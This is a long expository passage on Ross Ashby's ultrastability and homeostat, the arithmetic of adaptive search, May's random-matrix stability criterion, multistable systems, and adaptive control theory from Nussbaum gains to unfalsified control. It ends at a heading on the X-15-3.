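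In *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive*, Froese accepted Franchi's reading of the homeostat but rejected it as a theory of life, because he holds that living beings actively pursue goals. He added that heteronomy is central to computationalism, the view that thinking is a form of computation, and that this explains why computationalists have persistently failed to build lifelike agents. This explanation is hard to assess because those agents also differ from living things in many other ways, such as not growing or repairing themselves.

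Harvey objected to the reading itself. In *Standing on the Broad Shoulders of Ashby*, he distinguished steady variables from an active organism, and a purposeless mechanism from a purposeful organism. The second distinction helps answer the charge that the homeostat's behaviour is merely accidental. Chance decides which setting the machine finds, but every successful search leaves the magnets within their limits. The distinction does not explain where the purpose comes from, because Ashby set those limits.

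Egbert (2013) argued in *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive* that Ashby's work neither opposes nor directly supports modern ideas of biological autonomy. He recommended studying where adaptation and autonomy meet. This seems the most useful of the replies because it identifies the lack of an explanation for the essential variables. A theory of autonomy has to explain these variables, which a theory of adaptation can take as given.

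According to *Interpreting Ashby*, the disagreement depends partly on which edition of *Design for a Brain* one reads. The second edition (1960) leads directly to Franchi's view, while the first (1952) allows an opposite reading that is compatible with autonomy and autopoiesis. This may be partly because Ashby drew the second feedback loop in the 1960 edition as starting in the environment, which makes the environment look like a source of commands. In 1952 he had put more weight on the stability of organism and environment as a single system, which has no "outside" in the same sense. But the first edition also requires someone or something to define the essential variables, so choosing it does not settle where they come from.

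Franchi says in his *Author's Response* that he was only exploring an idea. This protects him from the objection that real organisms are active, but it also means that the homeostat is not evidence that life is passive.

### Organisms that produce their own limits

Barandiaran and Moreno criticise the early cyberneticists for reducing purpose to outward behaviour and feedback, and hold that genuine purpose depends on internal norms. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* reports this criticism and replies that Ashby's essential variables already are internal norms, because the system reorganises itself when they pass certain thresholds.

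That answer does not distinguish where a norm operates from where it came from. The homeostat's relays are inside its boxes, but Ashby put them there. The paper in effect concedes this by using autopoiesis to explain how an organism generates the constraints it must respect, and ultrastability to explain how the organism reorganises when its regulation fails.

A living cell shows what autopoiesis adds. The cell makes the membrane that holds in the chemicals it needs to make more membrane. If their concentration falls too low, the membrane fails and the cell ceases to exist. The way the cell produces itself therefore determines both that this concentration matters and at what point it becomes fatal. A homeostat still exists when its magnets reach 46 degrees, so its designer has to choose which variable matters and where its limit lies.

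Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, builds on this idea and defines autonomy as operational closure, which roughly means that a system's processes depend on one another and together keep the system going. An autonomous organism produces the conditions of its own survival, so some events are good or bad for it even if no observer chooses a standard. Di Paolo also asks whether a habit, and not only an organism, could be an autonomous identity. If so, an animal could come to protect a habit that does nothing for its survival, and its essential variables would no longer include everything it defends.

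Researchers disagree about whether these ideas belong in one theory with Ashby's. *Life After Ashby*, by Froese and Stewart, reports a growing consensus that the original concept of autopoiesis is necessary but not sufficient to distinguish living things, partly because it does not account for norms. Bich and Arnellos reject Froese and Stewart's conclusions in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology*. They grant that early work on autopoiesis used some of Ashby's terms, including ultrastability, but they call the two frameworks "radically incompatible" because their foundations and main applications differ. They may be right about the theories, but explaining a single organism can still require both kinds of explanation, because why a limit exists is a different question from how the organism stays within it.

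Self-production also doesn't solve Ashby's practical problem. It can explain why a certain temperature destroys a cell, but the organism still needs a sensor that gives it time to respond. According to *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, Di Paolo himself stresses that adaptive systems monitor their own states and act against threats, rather than merely happening to stay alive. That monitoring can be wrong even in an organism that produces itself. The girl who felt no pain had a body that grew and maintained itself like any other child's, but it gave her no warning at the stove.

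## How long the search takes

An ultrastable system with accurate sensors and a good setting in its repertoire can still fail if it takes too long to reach that setting. The homeostat's recorded searches ended within four trials. Ashby did not expect a larger machine to be so quick, and he warned that "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure".

### The expected number of trials

If every new setting has the same probability p of ending the search, the average number of trials is 1/p. With p = 1/10, the average is ten trials, though about one search in ten takes more than 22.

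Ashby calculated how long the search takes when one setting has to suit several environments. Suppose a setting has a 1 in 10 chance of being stable in any one environment, independently of the others. Its chance of being stable in all N environments is then 1 in 10ᴺ, so the search takes 10ᴺ trials on average. If the search for one environment takes one second, as Ashby assumed, the search for three takes 100 seconds and the search for twenty takes 3.2 billion centuries. A machine a million times faster would still need 3,200 centuries for twenty environments.

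If K of the M settings in a repertoire work, choosing at random takes an average of M/K trials, while going through the list without repeats takes (M + 1)/(K + 1). Avoiding repeats roughly halves the search when only one setting works, and saves less when several do. To shorten the search much further, a designer has to raise p, the proportion of settings that work, for example by filling the repertoire with settings likely to work, as some robot builders do when they prepare a set of gaits.

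### One setting for two environments

Ashby tested two environments on the homeostat. He put some connections under a stepping switch, kept others under hand control, and reversed one of the hand-controlled connections from time to time. At first, a reversal made the machine unstable and the switch moved. At the switch's second position, the machine happened to be stable with the connection in either direction, so later reversals did not move the switch. When he pushed a magnet, the response differed slightly depending on the connection's direction, so the machine had two different fields, both stable.

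This follows from the principle of ultrastability, because a setting that suits only one of the two conditions lasts only until the next reversal. The two-magnet equations from the earlier tests show how rare a suitable setting can be. In those equations, b and c were the units' effects on each other, and the pair was stable if bc was less than 1. If the operator switches c between 2 and −2, b has to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. When the stepping switch offers values of b spread evenly from −5 to 5, 55 per cent of them work for each value of c, but only 10 per cent work for both. If the two chances were independent, 30 per cent would work for both.

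The two conditions conflict here because a strong connection that helps in one does harm in the other. If c had alternated between 1 and 2, every b that worked for 2 would also have worked for 1, and the second environment would not have lengthened the search. Ashby's 10ᴺ is therefore only a guide, and may be far too low when environments conflict and far too high when they resemble each other. His example of a single solution to two problems was the snake, whose way of moving works in both undergrowth and water.

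### A thousand variables

An animal's environments can also be treated as one large environment with many variables, and the same difficulty then appears within a single system. Ashby compared three ways N variables might become stable, assuming each has a probability p of doing so in any given second.

- If all N must succeed in the same second, the average wait is 1/pᴺ seconds.
- If each can start only after the one before it has succeeded, the average wait is N/p seconds.
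- If they proceed separately, each takes 1/p seconds on average.

For 1,000 variables with p = 1/2, the first formula gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries. Ashby put the second wait at about 8 minutes and the third at about half a second. Both figures are too low, apparently because he multiplied by a half where his formulas divide by it. Each variable takes two seconds on average, so a thousand in succession take 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. When they proceed separately, the whole system takes as long as its slowest variable, which is about 11 seconds on average. These corrections don't change his conclusion, because they are tiny compared with the difference between minutes and 10²⁹¹ centuries.

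The same formulas cover arrangements in between, in which the variables of one group must all succeed together but the groups can take turns.

| How 1,000 variables become stable | Average time |
|---|---|
| All in the same second | 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| 50 groups of 20, one group after another | 20 months |
| 100 groups of 10, one group after another | 28 hours |
| One variable after another | 33 minutes |
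| Every variable separately | 11 seconds |

The time depends mostly on the size of the largest group that has to succeed together. Raising that size from 10 to 20 makes the search about 500 times longer, even though the total number of variables stays the same.

Ashby also imagined someone watching the last digits of passing number plates. To see 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 on ten consecutive cars, the observer would have to wait for about ten billion cars. If the observer may wait for a 0, then for a 1, and so on, about a hundred are enough. (Ashby said fifty, but each digit takes ten cars on average.)

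### How likely a large random system is to be stable

The first formula assumes that the chance of stability shrinks by the same factor with each added variable. Ashby tried to find out whether it does, using linear systems like the homeostat's and giving every coefficient aᵢⱼ a random whole number from −9 to 9. With two variables, about a quarter of such systems are stable. If each variable is stable on its own, the proportion rises to about three-quarters.

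For larger systems, Ashby had to draw up tables of random numbers and test them by hand. The work per table grew roughly as the fifth power of the number of variables, so he soon had to stop. He thought his results proved little, but recommended treating any large system as unstable until somebody shows otherwise.

Gardner and Ashby returned to the question in 1970 with computer simulations. They varied the connectance, the fraction of possible connections between variables that exist, and looked for critical values at which the system loses stability. According to *Complex systems in Ecology* (2022), their numerical results inspired the ecologist Robert May to build a mathematical model in 1972. Most ecologists then believed that ecosystems are so complex because complexity keeps them stable, and *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) says May intended his paper partly as a polemic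 against that view.

*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) lists what May assumed. The system has n variables, and each pair interacts with probability C, the connectance. The strengths of the interactions are random, with mean 0 and variance σ². Each variable on its own would return to equilibrium at a rate d. For large n, the system is then very likely to be stable if

d > σ√(nC)

and very likely to be unstable if d is smaller than the right-hand side. Roughly speaking, each variable receives about nC random influences. Because some are positive and some negative, their combined strength grows as the square root of their number, and self-regulation has to outweigh it.

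*Nestedness in complex networks* (2019) describes the result as a limit on the number of species in a stable system, which is right if C stays the same as species are added. The condition can also be written nC < (d/σ)², which limits the number of influences on each variable. If d = 1 and σ = 0.5, each variable can have about four influences. That allows 20 variables with a fifth of the possible connections, or 1,000 variables with 0.4 per cent of them. A very large system can therefore be stable if its parts are sparsely connected. Consistent with this, Battle's simulated homeostat settled sooner when it had fewer internal connections.

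Later work corrected May's result. *Dynamical Behaviour of a Large Complex System* points out that May gave no proof, and that Cohen and Newman showed twelve years later that his criterion can be false for some kinds of random matrix. In 2012, Allesina and Tang added predators and prey, whose effects on each other have opposite signs because the predator benefits and the prey suffers. If the correlation between these effects is ρ, the condition becomes d > σ√(nC)(1 + ρ). In the example above, a correlation of −0.5 would let each variable have 16 influences instead of four.

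Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable? Revisited*, drops the assumption of randomness and asks which structures keep a particular system stable. He splits each pair of effects into a balanced part, where one variable gains what the other loses, and a remainder. If the remainders are weak enough compared with the weakest self-regulation, the system is stable no matter how strong the balanced exchanges are. For example, the system x′ = −x + ky and y′ = −kx − y is stable for every value of k, because x² + y² always shrinks at the same proportional rate. Thorne presents this as a way to study how systems can stay stable as they grow, not as a refutation of May.

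For an ultrastable machine, these corrections show that p depends on how the designer builds the repertoire. Stepping switches filled from a table of random numbers produce systems much like May's. A designer who wired connections in pairs with opposite signs would make stable settings more common. But the designer controls only the machine's half of the connections, and the results apply only near a single equilibrium. An ultrastable system can also accept a field that never settles, provided the essential variables stay within their limits. None of these conditions gives the exact p for a real search, but they all suggest that random settings will almost never make a large, densely connected system stable.

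### Adapting in parts

A newborn animal has far more variables than the homeostat and still learns within a reasonable time. Ashby concluded that he had made the problem too hard by assuming that every variable constantly affects every other. The opposite extreme is a set of separate ultrastable systems, which he called iterated systems. An experiment with a sea anemone shows that one animal can contain such systems. G. H. Parker alternated bits of meat with bits of filter paper soaked in meat juice on one side of the animal's mouth. After eight or ten trials it took only the meat. When he moved to the other side of the mouth, the animal again accepted both and had to learn the difference again on that side.

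Iterated systems remove two other faults of the homeostat. A set of separate systems can be partly adapted, so it can improve gradually, as animals do. When one part finds a good setting, searches in the other parts do not disturb it, so the number of adapted parts can only rise.

But parts that never affect each other cannot cooperate. A driver's hands and feet can work independently for most of a journey, but they have to work together at a sharp corner. Ashby therefore looked for parts whose connections come and go. He used the part-function, a variable that is constant for some periods and changes during others, like the pressure on a car's brake pedal. While a variable is constant, it cannot pass on a change. Ashby showed that two parts of a system are independent if, and only if, everything between them stays constant. For example, freezing a segment of the spinal cord separates the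 brain from the lower cord just as cutting it would, but only while the segment stays frozen.

In a system of part-functions, different events therefore activate different groups of variables, which Ashby called dispersion. In the sense organs, for example, radiation with a wavelength of 0.5 thousandths of a millimetre excites the eye but not the skin, and beyond about 0.8 thousandths the reverse is true. Ashby argued that if only k of N variables are active at a time, finding a stable setting is about as hard as for a system of k variables. If ten of 1,000 variables are active at once, the relevant group size in the table above is ten. The table also assumes that the groups do not overlap. If they do, a change that helps one group may disrupt another.

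Ashby defines a multistable system as many ultrastable systems joined through their main variables, all of which are part-functions. Each step-mechanism responds only to the variables of its own subsystem and acts directly only on those. When two subsystems are active together, each is part of the other's environment, and they adapt to each other by the usual trial and error.

Ashby tested a small version with three units of the homeostat. He placed bars in the troughs of units 2 and 3 so that their magnets could move only one way from the centre. Unit 1 therefore interacted with unit 2 when its own magnet was above the centre line and with unit 3 when it was below. A stepping switch in unit 1 controlled how both other units affected it. The initial setting was unstable with unit 2. The first step gave a setting that worked with unit 2 but not with unit 3, and the second gave one that worked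 only with unit 3. The third step did not help, but the fourth gave a setting that worked with both, and the switch stopped.

The trace shows that the search continues until every combination that occurs is stable, but not that working in parts saves time. The machine found a setting that suited unit 2, then lost it while searching for one that suited unit 3, because the same switch controlled both connections. If only the signs of the connections mattered, a random switch position would suit both units about one time in four, so an ordinary search for a joint solution would also take about four trials. Working in parts could have saved time only if each connection had its own switch, which responded only to instability involving the unit it connected.

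When parts have separate step-mechanisms, the system can adapt piecemeal without being directed to. Ashby compared this with a reaction in which potassium chlorate turns one iron chloride into another. As usually written, the equation would require thirteen molecules to collide at once. The reaction actually goes through a series of much simpler collisions, which use up the ingredients before the rare large collision can occur. Suppose eight variables can become stable either all together or as two sets of four, with p = 1/2 for each variable. A given set of four takes 16 seconds on average to become stable, while all eight together take 256, so the system will usually settle as two sets of four.

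### What the environment must allow

This remedy works only if the environment also comes in parts. Ashby believed that the surroundings of living things usually do. His example was Jennings's description of an hour in the life of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond animal like *Stentor*. The animal meets the surface film, a jolt from a thrown stone, a patch of warm water, juice from a crushed plant and a mass of bacteria. Each of these affects it for only part of the hour.

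In the simplest environments the parts are independent, and the animal can deal with them in any order. In others the order matters. A puppy has to learn to run before it can learn to catch rabbits. Wolfe and Cowles taught chimpanzees to exchange tokens for fruit, and the animals then learned to open boxes that contained tokens, but only if they had mastered the exchange first. The whole task was too hard for them to learn at once. If the environment presents the stages in the wrong order, a multistable system has no way to rearrange them.

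Harder environments have parts that are usually separate but sometimes interact, and Ashby was much less certain about these. The hardest are so closely connected that, in his view, no known system could adapt to them. The second edition's chapter *Adaptation in the multistable system* (reissued 2008) keeps this division, treating richly joined environments briefly and concentrating on those whose parts exchange only a little information.

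Testing the parts one by one does not show whether an environment can safely be divided. In one of Ashby's numerical examples, each of three variables is stable on its own, and so is every pair, but the three together are unstable. A system that had adapted to each pair separately would become unstable the first time all three were active. It would then have to search again, this time with all three together.

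### Keeping earlier adaptations

The homeostat loses an old adaptation because it has one set of switches, and their current positions are its only record of past success. When conditions change from A to B, the search moves the switches away from the positions that suited A. Neural networks can forget earlier training in a similar way.

Ashby worked out when a system that adapts to A and then to B keeps its first adaptation. The response to A survives unchanged if, and only if, whenever it occurs, constant variables separate the variables that move from the step-mechanisms that changed during the adaptation to B. Permanently separate parts meet this condition. A multistable system can also meet it, with a barrier that needs to exist only while the system is responding to A.

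Chance partly determines whether the barrier exists, because Ashby assumed that dispersion scatters activity through the brain at random. Suppose a system has 100 step-mechanisms, one adaptation depends on ten of them, and learning another changes ten at random. The two sets will overlap about two times in three. With 10,000 step-mechanisms, the chance of an overlap falls to about 1 per cent, but the risk accumulates, so after a hundred later adaptations the first has only about a 37 per cent chance of being untouched.

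Ashby saw this interference as evidence that the brain is multistable. In an experiment by Müller and Pilzecker, people learned a lesson and took a test half an hour later. Those who rested in between recalled 56 per cent of it, and those who learned something else recalled 26 per cent. Other psychologists found that interference was greatest when the new material closely resembled the old, as Ashby expected, since similar stimuli should reach many of the same variables. But the same result would follow from any theory in which similar memories share parts of the brain, so these experiments do little to support multistability in particular.

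Ashby also suggested that step-mechanisms may become fixed after a time. C. P. Duncan gave rats an electric shock to the brain at various times after they ran through a maze. Rats shocked within about half an hour seemed to forget the maze, while those shocked later remembered it. If an early habit becomes fixed in this way, later searches have to work around it. For example, a young animal that has learned not to bump into things can then learn to find food, and the search will reject ways of finding food that conflict with the first habit. But the fixed part is no longer ultrastable, so if conditions change and the old habit does harm, the animal can recover only if the parts that are still free can compensate.

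Habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus, also reduces interference. Ashby connected unit 1 of the homeostat to unit 2 through a stepping switch and repeatedly moved magnet 1 through the same angle. Whenever this drove magnet 2 past its critical state, the switch changed position. After four changes, the switch reached a position that transmitted too little of the movement to drive magnet 2 past its critical state, and stayed there. Subsystems that keep disturbing each other should become independent in the same way. Ashby recognised that habituation cannot produce coordination, because it tends to remove interactions whether or not they might be useful.

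To account for coordination, Ashby pointed to the many occasions for learning. Putting the cap on a pen without damaging the nib draws on thousands of earlier attempts to get a finger into a ring, a key into a lock or a lace through a hole. Natural selection has coordinated the spinal reflexes through countless small tests, and Ashby thought ultrastability might do the same for learned behaviour. He admitted that he had no proof and that the problem needed much more study. The comparison shows that repeated selection can coordinate many parts, but it does not show how many trials an individual would need.

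Quick adaptation also requires that distress in one part not reset the others. Suppose that in each second an unadapted part has a 1 in 2 chance of finding a good setting, while an adapted part has a 1 in 10 chance of losing its setting to trouble elsewhere. The proportion of adapted parts then levels off at five-sixths, and a thousand parts will practically never all be adapted at once. According to ashby.info, Ashby noted in his journal some time after August 1956 that the feedback has to go "fairly accurately to the appropriate step-mechanisms". A designer who wants a large machine to adapt quickly therefore has to know, at least roughly, which settings affect which essential variables.

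### DAMS

Ashby tried to show all this with a machine called DAMS, for Dispersive and Multistable System. He made it from 100 valves connected at random, with neon lamps that switched on and off. The card index reproduced in ashby.info's *Other Index 4* lists his notes on the machine, including one that DAMS "is too small to show multistability". This is plausible, because adaptations would often overlap in a system with only a hundred parts.

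Ashby's other cards describe different problems with DAMS. The machine had too few resting states, and he noted that it would need much more internal independence to have many. The neon lamps' critical states did not do the same job as the homeostat's relays. The machine was also hard for an observer to understand, because its conditions had no "usual" values. At one point he took it apart to make it more uniform. He neglected it from March 1953 until August 1956, and a later card reads "DAMS was built by an ignoramus".

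The cards mention habituation in DAMS, but none records the machine learning a second task while keeping the first. They are only brief headings, so they do not show whether its size, its random wiring or its lamps were the main problem. Ashby did draw one lesson that agrees with his arithmetic, which a journal summary from the DAMS years on ashby.info describes as "the necessity for achieving success by stages". He also planned a successor, DAMS Mark II, and according to ashby.info he wrote in his notes for it that his artificial brain "must concentrate on selection".

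## Control engineering: how little must be known in advance

Ashby argued from examples and arithmetic that selection can take the place of knowledge. In the 1980s control engineers turned a version of this idea into theorems. They asked what a designer must know about a system to build a controller that is certain to stabilise it. Proofs about adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own settings while it runs, had until then relied on four assumptions, listed by Mårtensson (1985), in *Adaptive Stabilization of General, Multivariable, Continuous- or Discrete-Time Linear Systems*:

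1. The designer knows how many variables the system has.
2. Holding the output at zero leaves the rest of the system stable.
3. The designer knows how many integrations separate the input from the output.
4. The designer knows the sign of the input's effect.

Other researchers had just shown how to do without the first and fourth. Mårtensson replaced the second and third with a single weaker condition.

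### The unknown sign

Reversed ailerons violate the fourth assumption. The simplest system of this kind is x′ = ax + bu, where u is the control input. The designer knows only that a and b are constant and that b is not zero.

If b is positive, the rule u = −kx with k′ = x² is enough. The gain k rises as long as x differs from zero. Once bk exceeds a, x dies away and k stops rising. If b is negative, the same rule drives x away from zero, and the rising gain makes the runaway faster. In the early 1980s the control theorist A. Stephen Morse conjectured that no smooth controller could handle both signs. As *Funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2020) recounts, the mathematician Roger Nussbaum proved him wrong in 1983. *Funnel control* (2023) gives one version of the solution:

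u = N(k)x, with k′ = x² and N(k) = k² cos k.

As k rises, N(k) swings between positive and negative values, and the swings grow. The controller therefore pushes in one direction and then the other, harder each time. The proof that it settles has four steps.

1. Substituting for u gives x′ = (a + bN(k))x. Multiplying by x shows that x²/2 changes at the rate (a + bN(k))x², which equals (a + bN(k))k′.
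2. Adding up these changes gives x²/2 = c + ak + bF(k), where c depends on the starting values and F(k) = k² sin k + 2k cos k − 2 sin k.
3. Suppose k grew without limit. Then sin k would keep returning to 1 and −1, where F(k) is close to k² and −k². For large k these terms outweigh c + ak. If b is positive, the right-hand side would become negative near sin k = −1, and if b is negative, near sin k = 1. But x²/2 cannot be negative, so k must stop growing.
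4. Since k grows by the accumulated total of x², that total is finite, and x goes to zero.

Suppose a = 1, x starts at 1 and k starts at 0. If b = 1, x rises to about 2.3 before it falls, and k settles near 2.80, where the gain is about −7. If b = −1, the controller has to pass through a range of harmful gains first, then x peaks at about 7.1 and k settles near 6.13, where the gain is about 37.

The proof allows any starting value of k, so it applies again if b reverses after the system has settled. But k never falls, so the controller has to go through larger and larger gains. Starting from b = 1, x peaks at about 6.1 after the first reversal and about 11.1 after the second. In the single-flip example used earlier to define ultrastability, x never went beyond its critical value of 1.

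In Nussbaum's controller, the variable k serves as the step-mechanism, but it changes continuously instead of in jumps. There is no critical state, because k changes whenever x is not zero. The repertoire consists of every positive and negative gain.

Later versions relax the assumption that b is constant. If the size of b varies, it might be large whenever the gain is harmful and small whenever it helps. *Adaptive Control with Global Exponential Stability for Parameter-Varying Nonlinear Systems* (2022) therefore uses an "enhanced" Nussbaum function. For such a function, the accumulated positive gain must exceed the accumulated negative gain by any chosen factor at some points, and the reverse must hold at others. The function k² cos k does not meet this condition, because its swings grow too slowly and the two totals stay roughly equal.

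In *Nussbaum Function Based Approach for Tracking Control of Robot Manipulators*, Rahimi Nohooji and Voos (2024) combined Nussbaum's method with a neural network to control robot arms whose motors may push in an unknown direction. The network supplies estimates while the arm runs, so the designer does not need equations for the arm's dynamics. They confirmed the theory in numerical simulations, which do not show how a real arm would respond to the swings.

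### Searching through every controller

Mårtensson's theorem covers linear systems with any number of variables, inputs and outputs. The designer needs to know only the order of some fixed linear controller that would stabilise the system, not the controller itself. The order is the number of quantities the controller has to store, so a controller that just multiplies its current reading by a constant has order 0.

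The first step of the construction moves the controller's memory into the system, by attaching l extra integrators to it, where l is the order. What remains of the controller is a table of fixed numbers. For a system with one input, one output and l = 2, the table has nine entries. The search then works as follows:

1. If one table stabilises the system, so do all tables close enough to it. The good tables therefore fill a region, not just a point.
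2. Mårtensson defines an endless path that comes arbitrarily close to every possible table, much as a line wound at a suitable angle round a doughnut eventually comes close to every point on it. The path must keep passing through the good region.
3. The controller moves along the path as long as the system's signals are not zero. It moves more and more slowly for a given amount of signal as the total accumulates.
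4. In the good region the signals die away, so the total rises only a little more. By some later visit the movement has become so slow that the controller stops before it leaves the region.

This is very close to the minimum a designer must know in advance. Mårtensson cites a proof by Byrnes, Helmke and Morse that, for continuous-time systems, a controller of fixed structure needs such an order. If the designer does not know l, the search can also try different orders. A *Correction and simplification* to the journal version of the theorem appeared in 1993.

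Mårtensson called his controller "absolutely useless for every practical purpose" and valued it only as a proof of what is possible. In *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, Fu and Barmish (1986) gave the example of a first-order system with a = 1 and b = −1. Under a controller of Mårtensson's type, its output started at 1 and peaked at 300,000 before settling. The search slows down so that it doesn't overrun a good controller, but this also makes it spend longer on bad ones. Brogliato (1992) called the early behaviour of schemes based on Nussbaum's gain "quite violent".

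### Switching down a finite list

Fu and Barmish wanted a controller that keeps the system's swings in proportion to the initial disturbance. They assumed two more things: an upper limit on the number of variables, and a closed, bounded range for the system's parameters. The second assumption reduces the repertoire to a finite list, because each fixed controller that works for one system also works for slightly different ones, and a finite number of these groups of systems covers the whole range.

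The controller starts with the first item on the list and keeps a running total of the squared output over a recent interval. After a set wait, it checks whether the total has shrunk by the factor that a working controller would guarantee. If it hasn't, the controller moves to the next item. Some item on the list suits the system, so the switching stops at that item or earlier.

One of their examples is in effect the single-flip example with x′ = x + bu, where b is 1 or −1 and the two candidate gains are 2 and −2. If the first gain is wrong, x grows as x′ = 3x during the half-second wait, to about 4.5 times its starting value, and the second gain then brings it back. After a disturbance of 0.001, x therefore never exceeds 0.0045. An ultrastable system with its critical state at x = 1 would not act until x had grown a thousandfold.

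Because the test checks whether the signal is shrinking, not whether it is small, the controller does not drop a good setting that merely needs more time. The drawback is a longer wait. In another example, a family of second-order systems with one unknown parameter needs five candidates. If the first four fail, the controller waits at least 13.4 seconds in total before trying the fifth.

Their original rule goes down the list only once. If b reversed again after the controller had reached the last gain, the controller would have no gains left to try. To cope with measurement noise, they changed the rule so that the controller returns to the top of the list after the last gain. That change would also let it recover from a second reversal, although their theorem covers only systems that stay the same during the search.

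### Choosing by prediction or by past data

Trying controllers in a fixed order ignores information from the failed trials. In supervisory control, which Morse developed in the 1990s, each candidate controller comes with a model of the system it suits. A supervisor compares the models' predictions with what happens and switches to the controller whose model has recently predicted best. In the single-flip example, suppose x is 0.1 and the push u is −0.2. The model with b = 1 predicts that x will fall at 0.1 a second, and the model with b = −1 predicts that it will rise at 0.3 a second. One accurate measurement of the rate is enough to identify the correct model, long before x grows out of control.

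This approach is weak when no model fits well. Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007) warn that a controller chosen because it suits the model may destabilise the real system, probably when the new controller differs greatly from the one it replaces. This is a serious objection for unforeseen disturbances, since the designer will not have prepared models of them.

Michael Safonov and Tung-Ching Tsao developed unfalsified control, which selects controllers without using models. Their paper *The unfalsified control concept and learning* (1997) describes how to identify controllers that past data have not shown to miss the performance target, possibly before anyone connects them. The usual test calculates what command a candidate would have had to receive to produce the recorded push, then checks whether the recorded output would have been an acceptable response to that command.

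Suppose, for example, that every candidate has the form u = K(r − x), where r is the command, and the target is for x never to be more than twice as large as r. The system is x′ = x + bu with b = −1, but nobody knows this. With K = 2 and r = 0, the recorded push is u = −2x and x grows without bound. For each candidate, the command that fits the same record is r = x + u/K.

| Candidate K | Command that fits the record | Result of the test | If connected |
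|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | dropped | unstable |
| 3 | x/3 | dropped | unstable |
| 1 | −x | kept | unstable |
| −2 | 2x | kept | stable |

One run has eliminated K = 3 before the controller tried it. Candidates that survive the run may still be bad. K = 1 is one of these, and if the controller tries it next, the new data will rule it out too.

In *Stability of Unfalsified Adaptive Control Using Multiple Controllers*, Wang and Safonov prove that the method can guarantee stability if a finite set of candidate controllers contains a stabilising one and the performance measure always reveals instability in the data. The first condition is nearly the same as Ashby's requirement that the repertoire contain a setting that works.

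| Method | In place of the step-mechanism | In place of the critical state | Repertoire | Assumed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nussbaum's gain | k, which slides upwards | none, since k moves whenever x is not zero | gains of both signs and every size | a first-order linear system with b not zero |
| Dense search | position along the path | none, since it moves whenever there is a signal | all linear controllers of order l | a linear system that some controller of order l stabilises |
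| Switching down a list | the number of the current controller | a signal that has not shrunk enough after the wait | a finite list | a linear system with bounded parameters and a bounded number of variables |
| Supervisory control | the number of the current controller | better predictions from another model | one controller for each model | a system close enough to one of the models |
| Unfalsified control | the number of the current controller | data that contradict the current controller | a set of candidates | at least one candidate that works |

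### Which faults the guarantees cover

All these guarantees apply to a stated class of systems, but the designer does not have to list the members. Nussbaum's proof covers a reversed aileron, an aileron that has lost half its area, a heavier load, or a cause nobody had ever imagined, as long as it changes only the constants a and b. To that extent the theorems support Ashby's claim about the glass fibre, and they precisely define its limits.

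Every real actuator has a limit, so no system that uses one belongs to Nussbaum's class. Suppose that x′ = x + bu with b = −1, and that the push u cannot exceed 5 in either direction. Once x is above 5, it keeps growing even against the strongest push. Nussbaum's controller took x to 7.1 from a start of 1, so it would fail on this machine, although a better controller could have succeeded. Large early swings can therefore cause instability when the actuator is limited, even though the theorem rules it out for systems without that limit.

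In *Data, consistency and feedback*, Tsao and Safonov (1994) called the performance guarantee of robust control a "mathematical fiction" because it depends on limits on the model's error that nobody can verify. The criticism has some merit, but it also applies to their own approach, which has the same unverifiable condition as Ashby's repertoire. Safonov claims in *Robust Control Feedback and Learning* that the theory allows systems to compensate for battle damage and equipment failures, but this claim depends on that condition.

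### Noise and unmodelled dynamics

Measurement noise can make these controllers fail even when the fault is inside the stated class. Fu and Barmish simulated the k² cos k controller with a small ripple of 0.25 sin 100t added to the measured output. Because k grows with the square of the measurement, the ripple alone kept raising k by about 0.03 every second, until the gain reached values with the wrong sign and the system became unstable. Their modified switching controller kept x near zero under the same ripple.

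Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) made a more general attack in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. They examined the leading adaptive methods of the time, most of which adjust their settings to make the system follow a reference model. Researchers had proved in the late 1970s that such methods were stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew the third item on Mårtensson's list exactly. Rohrs and colleagues objected that every physical system has fast dynamics that no model includes, such as the bending of a structure or the lag of a valve, and is subject to disturbances, even if only hum from the electricity supply.

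The trouble comes from the way the controller adjusts its settings. It multiplies the error by another signal and adds up the products over time. If both signals contain a wave of the same frequency, the product usually has an average that is not zero. The total then grows without limit, however small the waves are, and it raises the controller's gain. Rohrs and colleagues found two ways in which this can happen:

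- The operator's command contains a wave at a frequency where the real system does not match the reference model.
- A disturbance of any frequency, even a constant one, affects the output.

The rising gain eventually excites the fast dynamics that the designer left out. The second route worried Rohrs and colleagues more, because disturbances may have any frequency and are therefore hard to filter out.

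With x′ = x + u and the known-sign rule u = −kx and k′ = x², the system is stable on paper for every k above 1. But if u reaches the system through two lags of a tenth of a second each, which the designer has ignored, it is stable only for k between 1 and 16.2. If k has settled at 2 and the measurement contains the ripple that Fu and Barmish used, k will climb to 16.2 in about seven and a half minutes, and an observer would see nothing wrong until then.

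Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the published algorithms with confidence in practical designs. According to a timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021), a range of modifications for robustness followed, and adaptive control later gained wide industrial use and renewed interest from aerospace. One common remedy stops the adjustment when the error is no larger than the expected noise. Another makes the settings leak slowly back towards safe values. A third, called projection, keeps them within fixed bounds. In the example, a cap of k = 10 would prevent the slow climb to instability.

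In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove that adaptive control with projection is robust to unmodelled dynamics when the system is linear and the controller can measure every variable. Each remedy requires some of the knowledge that the adaptive controller was supposed to do without. To choose a gain cap of 10, the designer has to know roughly how slow the ignored lags may be, and the controller then cannot handle any fault that needs a higher gain.

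Giving the system varied commands also helps, because they let the controller identify its settings accurately. Rohrs and colleagues accepted this but did not regard it as a cure. The variation has to be mainly at low frequencies, since high-frequency commands are one of the causes of the trouble, and even then the system may tolerate only extremely small modelling errors.

### The loss of the X-15-3

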